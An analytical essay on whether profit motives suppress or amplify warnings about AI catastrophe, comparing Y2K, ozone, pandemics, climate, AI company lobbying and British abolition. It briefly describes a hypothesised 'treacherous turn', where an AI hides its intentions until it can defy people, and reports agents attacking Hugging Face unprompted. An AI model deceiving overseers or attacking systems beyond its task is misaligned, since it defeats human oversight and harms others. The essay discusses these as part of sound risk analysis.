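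Whoever is right about the spending, incentives did not make people neglect Y2K. Managers who spent too little risked a lawsuit if anything broke, while those who spent too much risked little blame because nobody could prove that the repairs had been unnecessary. Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on the problem, argued that boards of directors would never have let companies squander hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). But a board that feared lawsuits might have approved unnecessary repairs. Consultants also profited from the work, though Quiggin thinks they amplified an existing fear.

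Y2K had a fixed deadline and a fault that a juror could easily understand. A company that neglects AI safety faces no such deadline, and its victims may struggle to show which decision harmed them.

Ozone depletion is a better example of a disaster that people prevented, because there is little doubt that the danger was real. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

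The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had resisted regulation for years but began supporting international limits in 1986. It was well placed to sell substitutes, and a treaty would bind its competitors too. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the banned substances, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by around 2066.

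Governments did much less about pandemics before Covid-19, although SARS, swine flu and Ebola had all given them reason to prepare. In September 2019 an international panel warned that a respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people. A New Zealand epidemiologist quoted in Pundit's *Up and Down with COVID-19* had been "preaching to empty halls" for years about the need to prepare. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021, and the International Monetary Fund expected economic losses of $13.8 trillion.

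Once Covid-19 was spreading, companies developed vaccines within a year, and Pfizer's brought in nearly $37 billion in 2021. Few companies could have earned close to that much by preventing the outbreak. Even a disaster on that scale led to only modest preparation for the next one. In 2021 a panel for the G20 group of large economies asked for at least $15 billion a year in additional international funding for preparedness. The losses from Covid-19 equal about 900 years of funding at that level. The Pandemic Fund, which governments and donors opened at the World Bank in 2022, raised about $2 billion in its first two years. Countries adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025 but left its rules on sharing virus samples for later negotiation.

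Climate change is harder to classify. Governments signed a convention on it in 1992, yet the world now emits over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990. The harm was difficult to see at first, the remedy meant replacing most of the world's energy supply, and some of the largest companies stood to lose from that change. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the delay. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, points out that decades of climate research failed to bring about vigorous action, while Y2K prompted an expensive response with almost no serious peer-reviewed research behind it.

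Societies have taken some action on climate change, though. The cost of solar power fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, partly because governments had subsidised it early, and a large industry now gains from cutting emissions. Before the Paris Agreement, forecasters expected nearly 4°C of warming by 2100 under existing policies. They now expect a little under 3°C, which is still dangerous.

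AI safety resembles the ozone case when a company can sell a safer product, as DuPont hoped to do with its substitutes. It looks more like climate change if the only reliable fix is to delay more powerful systems, because the companies, their investors and many of their customers would lose something. People who disagree about whether society will act may therefore be disagreeing about how expensive the fix will be.

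The answer also depends on the choice of cases. People think of cases that fit their expectations, such as the ozone layer for optimists or the outbreak of war in 1914 for pessimists. A fairer test would collect a representative sample of warnings, chosen without regard to outcome, and count how many were followed by disaster. One of Schubert's readers suggested this but thought it would be hard. False alarms and prevented disasters look the same afterwards, which is why people still argue about Y2K. The world has also avoided nuclear war, but it came close several times, so luck may be part of the reason.

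The historical record is even less useful for judging extinction risks. Nobody would be alive to record a failure, so any generation that looks back will find that humanity has always survived.

### Whether people need a warning shot

The ozone hole and Covid-19 both prompted more government action than years of forecasts had. Many people therefore expect governments to act on AI only after a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the case for this view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House, a British institute of international affairs. They argue that countries have failed to agree on international rules because the United States and China put national advantage first, smaller powers fear losing access to the technology, and no international body can force anyone to comply.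 They don't blame a lack of foresight. A crisis could make inaction worse for governments than cooperation.

One of their examples is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. Within five months, governments had adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping affected countries. Cold War tensions had previously blocked such agreements. It helped that the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could host the negotiations. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments also worked mainly through existing institutions, in this case central banks, finance ministries and the G20.

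Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare for an AI crisis by drafting treaties, agreeing which risks are unacceptable and building the means to shut models down. They think comprehensive rules would be most likely if a crisis hurt all the major powers at once, as the banking collapse did. An accident that harmed only one might tempt the others to press ahead. The paper can't show how often crises lead to good rules, since its main cases were all crises that had provoked a large response. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that many crises change nothing and others produce bad rules.

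Some campaigners argued in 2026 that people can understand a catastrophe without suffering one. They said that most people have not paid attention to AI or have misunderstood it, and that both problems can be corrected without anyone dying. Job losses could also turn voters against the technology. Most importantly, politicians could usually survive the disasters they failed to prevent, but advanced AI might kill them too. A president who believed this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

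These campaigners cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But the example also shows that leaders can be fully convinced a technology is dangerous and still race to build it. Governments that grasped the danger built the bomb as fast as they could because they feared that an enemy would get it first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but couldn't agree on how to do it.

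Another objection is that abstract arguments seldom change people's minds, because many beliefs depend on emotion. But people can be frightened without a real disaster. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". AI incidents that fall short of disaster, such as those of 2026, might have a similar effect.

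Waiting for a warning shot is risky because there may not be one. An AI system able to cause an accident on the scale of Chernobyl might be only slightly less capable than one able to cause irreversible harm. If developers crossed that gap in a year, a response as fast as the nuclear conventions of 1986 would come in time, but one as slow as the Basel III rules on bank capital would not. Regulators agreed on those rules about two years after the worst of the financial crisis, then phased them in over many more.

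The warning might also never come if AI systems can hide their intentions. Some researchers fear a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to defy people successfully. A weaker system might try too early and fail, and Christiano said that seeing this happen would change his mind about the risk. A more careful system would give no such evidence. *The lethal reality hypothesis* describes the general problem as loose feedback. People who stopped growing food would soon go hungry and start again, but nobody would be left after an extinction to learn from it.

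### Whether attention lasts

Even a shocking event may not hold people's attention for long enough. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in American public life, fifteen years after his book on why voters stay ignorant. It has five stages:

1. Experts or interest groups worry about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event, or something else, alarms the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
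3. They realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. Interest returns only now and then.

The third stage makes the cycle relevant to incentives. Drivers shocked by smog, for example, may lose their enthusiasm for clean air when they learn that they would have to drive less. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down might likewise change their mind after learning that their pension fund depends on those companies.

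Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if it hurt only a minority, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was no longer exciting. AI risk fits this description only partly. Extinction would harm everyone, but until it happened people would have no suffering of their own to remind them of the danger. Many people benefit from AI, which fits the second condition. But AI is unlikely to become boring while it keeps changing people's work and producing surprises, so public attention may return to its risks more often than it did to smog.

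Downs noted that the agencies and programmes people create at the height of public interest almost always persist after attention fades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his theory against 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In five policy areas, including defence, welfare and transport, this activity averaged 66 per cent higher after its peak decade than before it. Interest did not fall back to where it had started, although some of the increase may reflect the general growth of government, and reorganising an office doesn't always change its policy.

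Public support can also persist after attention fades. Americans largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked about the biggest problems, but they continued to support environmental protection, according to Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*. President Nixon established the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, when interest was high, and it was still there to work on the ozone treaty in the 1980s.

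Other agencies fared worse. Downs's example of an institution that outlasted public interest was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Johnson created as part of his "War on Poverty". In 1972 it already had far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively. Congress replaced it within three years and abolished its successor in 1981. An AI agency founded after a warning shot could lose its funding in the same way, and it would need to keep hiring scarce experts to understand each new generation of models.

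## The case that commercial interests draw attention to AI danger

Some critics of the AI industry think companies talk about catastrophe because it is profitable. This would reverse the relationship assumed so far, in which private gain is an obstacle to concern about AI. If the critics are right, the claim about incentives fails at its second step, because the pursuit of profit makes people think more about AI's long-term future.

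### How talk of catastrophe can pay

Most technology hype is about something promised soon, such as a headset that everybody will wear next year, and fades when the promise fails. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes a longer-lasting kind, "deep hype", in which people promise that a technology will transform civilisation at an undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now. The paper's main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

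Fear, like hope, can sustain deep hype, because people who predict that AGI might kill everyone assume that it is coming and will be immensely powerful. An investor may doubt that AGI will cause a catastrophe but still believe it will be that powerful. The prospect of such power appeals especially to venture capitalists, who expect most of their companies to fail and need a few to earn enormous returns. An investor who sees a 1 per cent chance that a company will one day be worth $10 trillion can justify valuing it at $100 billion, even if it is otherwise worthless. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, at a valuation of $300 billion.

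The theory is out of date in one respect. Belsunces Gonçalves called AGI almost entirely speculative, but people can now check some of the claims. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Talk of danger may also attract employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and offers it as evidence that competition can make AI safer. It is also an admission that a reputation for safety is worth money, although a company that profits from this reputation may really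 be safe.

News organisations have a commercial reason to report the danger, since a story about extinction will probably attract more readers than one about auditing standards. Grba says in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that eager coverage spreads speculation about AI and adds sensationalism, but Grba does not measure the size of either effect.

### Rules that favour large companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, uses "regulatory capture" to describe a company seeking rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, though the term usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. He was already accusing Anthropic of this in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He repeated the charge in November, when Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs and government power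 to block training or releases. Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Suppose that audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.1 per cent of its sales on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million in sales would spend half. Whether the start-up would face this expense depends on which companies the law covers. Amodei's outline is for "frontier AI legislation", and a law that applied only to developers of the most capable models would exempt the start-up. But some safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, and Sacks's objection becomes stronger as a law covers more of them.

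Sacks also suspects the large companies of wanting to stop competing. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei's November proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build the next one, which would keep the leading company ahead if every company waited equally long.

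However, companies that sincerely wanted to solve their collective action problem might agree to the same wait. They would benefit from it whether their agreement was a cartel or a sincere safety measure, so the benefit doesn't distinguish the two. DuPont gained from a treaty that bound its competitors, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer. It would be more useful to check whether the companies spent the extra time on safety research or simply raised their prices.

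Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do. Liability could work for a program that wipes a hospital's records, but nobody could sue after human extinction. Amodei has replied that treating all regulation as capture is "an overly simplified picture of the world", since many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

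A company can gain from hype without gaining from regulation. A start-up that raises money by promising superintelligence benefits from excitement but not from compulsory audits. The investor Marc Andreessen promotes AI as world-changing technology and opposes regulating it. Lobbying for strict rules is therefore hard to explain as advertising, though Sacks would expect it from a market leader.

### When the warnings come

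If companies use warnings as advertising, they should warn most when they are raising money. Belsunces Gonçalves asserts that predictions about when AGI will arrive "often reflect funding cycles", and notes that in January 2025, three months before OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company knew how to build AGI. But Belsunces Gonçalves does not compare predictions made near funding rounds with those made at other times, so the timing could be a coincidence.

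Critics made a similar complaint about Anthropic in 2026. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and on 26 October the company published the prospectus for its initial public offering. In the blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) joked that Anthropic already had a marketing department called "existential risk". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thought Amodei was sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public".

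The share sale was under way well before the September essay. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, both companies filed to sell shares in June, in the same two weeks that they published papers calling for a global slowdown and released new flagship models. Critics can cite this as a second time that warnings coincided with a share sale. But it also makes the September timing less striking, because a company that warns often will have warned recently whenever it sells shares. Amodei, for example, had published another long warning in January, as VandeHei reported.

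A rough calculation shows that the dates prove little. The prospectus came 44 days after the September essay. But of the 308 days between the January warning and the end of November, 132 fell within 44 days after the warnings of January, June or September. If Anthropic had published the prospectus on a random day in that period, there would have been a 43 per cent chance of it following one of those warnings at least as closely.

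In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave other reasons for speaking when he did. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Anthropic's bankers didn't control either development, but Amodei could still have timed the essay to suit the company.

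Amodei also kept warning about AI after Anthropic had sold its shares. The company sold $81.3 billion worth before trading began on 19 November, and he published his proposals for legislation eleven days later. By then he no longer needed warnings to sell those shares, but he may have had other commercial reasons to continue, since Anthropic still has a share price to support.

Anthropic's prospectus is poor evidence that the company's warnings about AI are either advertising or candour. It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) points out that every company that goes public has to list its risks. Anthropic's list ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and its lawyers had good reason to include anything that shareholders might later sue over. The shares closed 17 per cent above the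 offer price on their first day, according to *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026). The warnings therefore did not scare buyers away, though nobody knows what the price would have been without them.

The timing counts against one simple version of the claim about neglect, which is that the need to please investors keeps companies quiet about catastrophe. Anthropic was not quiet about it in the months before its share sale.

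### Who gives the warnings

Many early warnings came from people who did not stand to profit from them, whereas the advertising theory also implies that most warnings should come from people who do. In the 1960s, the mathematician Jack Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about existential risks in 2002, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a book about losing control of AI in 2019. Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

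Money may still have helped these ideas spread. Grba notes that the technology industry praised Bostrom's work and helped fund the study of existential risk in the first two decades of this century. Support from rich donors may explain why a university later had an institute to study Good's idea, though it can't explain why he had it.

Outsiders also spoke first in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a charity, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. About eight weeks later, Altman warned the US Senate about AI. Belsunces Gonçalves reverses the order, which makes the industry look more like the source of the alarm than it was. The charity did have some connection to business, though, since one of its funders was Elon Musk, who founded an AI company that year.

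The theory has even more trouble explaining warnings from departing employees. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation statement reached a mass audience in September 2026, said that people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen report that some people still at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. Former and current employees often own shares, so they may not be impartial, but a halt to training would probably not make those shares more valuable.

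Executives who warn people about AI's dangers can also lose political allies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, Washington was losing patience with the leaders of AI companies.

### What companies ask for

If companies warn about AI only for publicity, they should not support measures that would cost them much. OpenAI's record fits this prediction. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate to license powerful AI models, but in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. Anthropic cautiously supported the bill after asking for weaker enforcement, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition is a problem for Sacks's theory, because OpenAI is a large company and the bill would have spared almost every small one.

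Anthropic's requests have since become more demanding. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the company's earlier advocacy had been limited to transparency laws, export controls and data collection. A company proposal with the same title, published that month, said the government should be able to block the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. By November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training too. A company that only wanted publicity would hardly need to ask for the government to have such power over it, though one that wanted to hold back its competitors might.

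A company risks little by asking for a law while legislators are unlikely to pass one. The September warnings met what PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) called "political intransigence in Washington", and eleven weeks later there were still no new laws. A company's actions when a strict bill is close to passing, as in California, are better evidence of what it wants. So are its voluntary sacrifices, such as Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks.

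The details of a rule can also make it weaker than it sounds. In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would soon be tempted to apply for one, and might hesitate to write a harsh report. Amodei has since proposed making evaluators compulsory by law, which addresses the first objection but not the one about pay.

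### Which dangers people hear about

A self-interested warning may still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. The profit motive does affect how much anyone should learn from the warning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is as dangerous as a company claims, and that the company would issue its warning 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. The warning should raise their estimate only to about 13 per cent. If the warning came instead from an academic with nothing to gain, who would give it 50 per cent of the time if the danger were real but only 5 per cent of the time otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 53 per cent.

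Many critics accept that the long-term danger may be real but object that commercial interests decide which dangers people hear about. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, say they take long-term risks seriously but think that superintelligence gets "outsized attention". They call it a convenient worry for AI companies, because either AI stays under control and profits are safe, or it destroys humanity and profits no longer matter. A company can also fund safety research and look responsible without answering for the harm it does now, such as discrimination by its products or the water and electricity its data centres use.

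This leaves out accidents that could ruin a company without ending the world. It also fits Amodei's warnings only partly, since his September essay listed cyberattacks and economic disruption alongside loss of control, and those could bring lawsuits or new taxes within a few years. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have found in experiments that reading about existential risk does not make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. Müller and Spielkamp make a stronger case when they write about money and access, which can affect policy without changing public opinion. They note that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. It also paid for a fellow in the office of a senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

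Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of "malicious superintelligence and killer robots" have overshadowed the question of who will control the people who control AI. In his worst case, a few companies own most of the world's cognitive labour, and the rich, who no longer need workers, soldiers or taxpayers, dismantle democracy. Most people end up destitute or even dead. That would be as permanent as many of the disasters that AI companies warn about, but the companies have less commercial reason to warn about it. They can offer their own safety research as part of the answer to uncontrollable AI, whereas one of Carvalho's main remedies for concentrated power is competition policy, so warning about it would invite the government to break them up.

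Carvalho himself mostly blames people's fixation on the technology, but he also thinks they avoid unpleasant thoughts about their own lives. In a 2023 survey he cites, 62 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28 per cent expected it to affect their own job. If he is right, people could easily overlook the economic dangers even if no company had a reason to talk about something else.

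## Whether economic conditions determine which ideas spread

People disagree about whether warnings about AI are suppressed or funded for profit, but both sides assume that money influences which ideas a society takes seriously. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels gave the best-known general account of that influence, and historians have since tested similar accounts on cases much older than AI.

### Marx, Engels and historical materialism

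Historical materialism is Marx and Engels's view that the way a society produces what it needs to live shapes its laws, politics and ideas. Marx summarised it in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). He distinguished the forces of production, such as machines and skills, from the relations of production, which determine who owns the machines and who works for whom. He argued that these relations form the economic structure of a society, on which law and politics rest and to which "definite forms of social consciousness" correspond.

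Marx also explained how ideas change. As technology improves, old rules of ownership begin to hold it back. A guild rule limiting each master to two or three weavers does little harm while everyone weaves by hand, but it holds back production once someone builds a power loom. A period of revolution then begins, and the laws and ideas that suited the guild give way "sooner or later". Marx advised historians not to judge such a period by what people believed they were fighting about, just as one doesn't judge a man by his opinion of himself.

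The theory is about whole societies, so a few individual exceptions don't refute it. Engels, for example, worked for his family's cotton business in Manchester and used his earnings to support Marx. A country that acted against its economic interest for decades would be harder to explain.

By 1890 Engels was complaining about followers who explained everything by economics. In his letter *Engels to J. Bloch*, he called production the "ultimately determining element" in history but denied that it was the only one. He argued that constitutions, legal theories and religious beliefs also affect events and often decide what form a conflict takes. He wrote that nobody could show that economic necessity alone made Brandenburg, rather than another small North German state, a great power, or explain the consonants of High German by economics without looking ridiculous. He admitted that he and Marx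 were partly to blame for the exaggeration, because they had spent so much time defending their main principle against people who denied it.

The letter makes the theory more believable but also harder to test. Engels wrote that the economic movement "finally asserts itself" among countless accidents, but he did not say how long that might take. If a society keeps an unprofitable belief for fifty years, a defender of the theory can still say that more time is needed.

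It is easier to test the theory after splitting it into three claims:

- Economic conditions produce ideas, so that people would not have thought of them otherwise.
- Economic conditions select among ideas that already exist, so that the ones that suit powerful people spread.
- Economic conditions limit which ideas people can act on.

A poor farming family may agree that children belong in school instead of at work but still need them at harvest time, so economic conditions limit how far the family can act on the idea. If factory owners who need literate clerks start paying for schools and pamphlets, they help to select the idea. Economic conditions would have produced it only if nobody could have thought of it before there were factories.

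Marx went further than any of these when he wrote that mankind "inevitably sets itself only such tasks as it is able to solve". On this view, people recognise a problem only once the means of solving it exist or are beginning to form.

### What interests leave open

The German sociologist Max Weber agreed that interests drive people's conduct, but he thought ideas often determine its direction. He compared ideas to railway switchmen, who determine which track a moving train takes.

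Weber's main example was salvation. People in many societies have wanted to be saved, but what they wanted to be saved from depended on their picture of the world. Someone who believed in an endless cycle of rebirth might hope for eternal rest and withdraw into contemplation. Someone who believed in sin and a demanding creator might try to serve God through disciplined work. He called the wish for salvation an "ideal" interest, to distinguish it from material interests such as income.

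Weber also noticed something close to selection. Peasants, who depended on the weather, tended towards magic. Officials preferred orderly ritual, and warriors often believed in fate. But he treated these as tendencies and pointed out many exceptions. Townspeople who lived by trade and crafts, for example, had at various times taken up almost every kind of religion, from the worship of Krishna to Puritanism.

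The economist John Maynard Keynes gave less weight to interests. He ended *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) by arguing that "the power of vested interests is vastly exaggerated" compared with the slow spread of ideas. He thought ideas spread slowly because few people accept new economic or political theories after the age of 25 or 30. If so, a minister of 55 will be applying ideas that are at least 25 years old, even if nobody profits from them any longer. Keynes did not count cases to support his claim. Many governments adopted his own theory after the Second World War, but it also suited politicians who wanted to justify public spending.

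Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, made the argument more exact in 2014. Economists usually model a ruler or a lobby as choosing the action that best serves its interests. Rodrik pointed out that making that choice requires ideas about what one wants, how the world works and what one could do. The same interest in raising as much revenue as possible will lead a dictator to tax people heavily if he thinks they can't escape, and lightly if he thinks they will hide their income or rebel.

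China's leaders refused to consider market reforms while Mao was alive. They later let farmers sell grain at market prices once they had delivered a fixed quota to the state at the official price. The planners got the idea from black markets, where farmers were already selling grain illegally. Under the new system, farmers earned more, the state kept its cheap grain, and the party leadership was among those who benefited most. The party still wanted to stay in power, as it had under Mao, but it had learned a better way to do so.

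Rodrik also complained that theories based on interests are too easy to adjust to fit the outcome. When a reform passes despite opposition that seemed powerful, the theorist can decide that the opponents weren't very powerful. Engels's "finally" raises the same difficulty. To avoid it, researchers have to measure the interests separately from the outcome.

Mukand and Rodrik (2018), in *The Political Economy of Ideas*, later treated ideas and vested interests as influencing each other. Ash, Mukand and Rodrik, in *Economic Interests, Worldviews, and Identities*, modelled politicians who search for "memes", stories and slogans that change voters' views of who they are or how the world works. A model like this shows that ideas could matter even when everyone pursues their own interests, but historical evidence is needed to establish how much they have mattered.

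### The abolition of British slavery

Britain is a good test of whether economic conditions determine which ideas spread, because its ships carried more than 3 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic and many Britons grew rich from slavery. Yet in 1807 the House of Commons voted by 283 to 16 to end the slave trade, and in 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams gave an economic explanation for Britain's abolition of slavery. He argued that profits from slavery had helped to finance Britain's industrial revolution, and that industrial capitalists then turned against slavery. After American independence, the sugar planters of the British West Indies lost cheap supplies and faced stronger foreign competition, and British manufacturers saw less and less reason to protect them. Williams accepted that many abolitionists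 were sincere, but he thought the moral case they were already making succeeded because the planters had lost their economic importance.

Seymour Drescher checked the trade figures in *Econocide* (1977) and found that the slave economy was growing before 1807, when Williams's argument implies it should have been shrinking. Around 1770 the British colonies supplied roughly a third of the sugar that reached North Atlantic markets. By 1806 they supplied more than half, partly because a revolution had wrecked the plantations of Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony. Drescher concluded that Britain had killed off a profitable business, which is what his title refers to.

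Later estimates from the Slave Voyages database support him. British ships took about 832,000 captives from Africa between 1751 and 1775, or 33,000 a year. From 1801 until the trade ended, they took about 284,000, or roughly 40,000 a year. The historian Roger Anstey put the average profit on British slaving voyages between 1761 and 1807 at just under 10 per cent, a respectable return for the time.

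Defenders of Williams have replied that a growing industry can still be in trouble. David Ryden argued in 2009 that the planters were producing too much sugar, so prices fell and many planters were losing money by 1807. Planters in the older colonies could even gain from a ban on importing slaves, because it would hold back newer colonies that needed more workers. This may help explain why Parliament met so little resistance in 1807, but not why so many people who owned no plantations had been demanding the ban for twenty years.

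Few of the people who petitioned against the British slave trade or boycotted West Indian sugar stood to make money from abolition. More than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the trade in the winter of 1787–88, although the town's mills spun slave-grown cotton. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people had given up West Indian sugar.

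In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown tried to explain why British abolitionists acted when they did. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades, but there had been hardly any organised effort against it. Brown thought that the American War of Independence changed this. British writers mocked American slave owners for demanding liberty, and Americans answered that British merchants had sold them the slaves. After Britain lost the war, many Britons wanted to prove that their empire was moral, and opposing the slave trade became a way to win respect.

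Religious groups had their own reasons for supporting abolition. Nine of the twelve founders of the London abolition committee in 1787 were Quakers, and Evangelical Anglicans hoped the campaign would make their wider programme of moral reform more popular. Brown therefore gives interests a large role, but they are mostly what Weber called ideal interests, such as reputation and religious influence.

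Abolition was also expensive. In 1833 Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of what the government spent in a year. The 800,000 people it freed received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, counting naval patrols, lost trade and higher sugar prices.

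The claim that economic conditions produce ideas fits the history of antislavery poorly. Quakers and Mennonites in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688, long before there were cotton mills. The Dutch had one of the most commercial economies in the world, but they never developed a mass antislavery movement and kept slavery in their American colonies until 1863.

The strong claim that ideas spread only when they serve economic interests also fails, since Britain turned against slavery even though doing so made it poorer. The weaker claim that economic interests help some ideas spread is harder to rule out. The historian David Brion Davis suggested that condemning slavery made factory work look free by comparison, which suited employers. Employers may well have liked the idea for that reason, but there is little evidence that they funded or led the antislavery movement.

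Economic conditions limited what abolitionists could achieve, or at least how easily they could achieve it. British slave owners were a small group with plantations an ocean away, and the government could borrow enough to buy them out. The electoral reform of 1832 had also removed many of their allies from Parliament, soon after a huge slave revolt in Jamaica had shown how much force maintaining slavery would require. In the United States, enslaved people had a market value of about $3 billion in 1860, more than all the country's railways and factories. Americans had heard the same moral arguments as the British, but abolition there took a civil war.

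Abolition shows that a large industry can lose to people who have little to gain from defeating it. But it is only one case, and it is famous partly because the reformers won, so it can't settle whether economic conditions generally determine which ideas spread.

### Who pays for AI research

Companies can influence research by choosing which questions to pay people to study, so they rarely need to suppress an idea. They fund a great deal of AI research. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 21 per cent of new AI PhD graduates went into industry in 2004, compared with about 70 per cent in 2020. They also found that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021.

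Stanford University's AI Index, which counts a broader group of "notable" models, found that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of them in 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. Universities still produced more of the most cited papers than companies did. University researchers can study a company's model, but they usually need the company's permission to examine its internal workings.

Money explains much of the shift. According to Ahmed and colleagues, American government agencies other than the defence department spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, while companies around the world spent more than $340 billion. The comparison overstates industry's advantage because the company figure is global and includes spending on products. But even a tenth of that figure would have been more than twenty times what the agencies spent.

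In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that company researchers covered a narrower range of subjects than academics did. Companies specialised in deep learning, which trains large neural networks using a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, on applications in health and on the social and ethical effects of AI.

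Firms may have hired people who already believed in deep learning, rather than changing anyone's mind with money, and those people turned out to be right about how much it could do. A field should become narrower when one method works much better than the rest. But the success of deep learning is a weaker defence for neglecting its social effects, because it made those effects more important to study.

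University researchers have not always discussed potential harms either. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited machine learning papers for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). Only 15 per cent explained how the work met a social need, and 1 per cent discussed how it might do harm. Between 2008–09 and 2018–19, the share of these papers with an author from a large technology company rose from 13 to 47 per cent. But papers without such authors also said little about harm, so academic habits probably explain part of the omission. Researchers at both universities and companies have a reason to report higher scores if they want their papers accepted.

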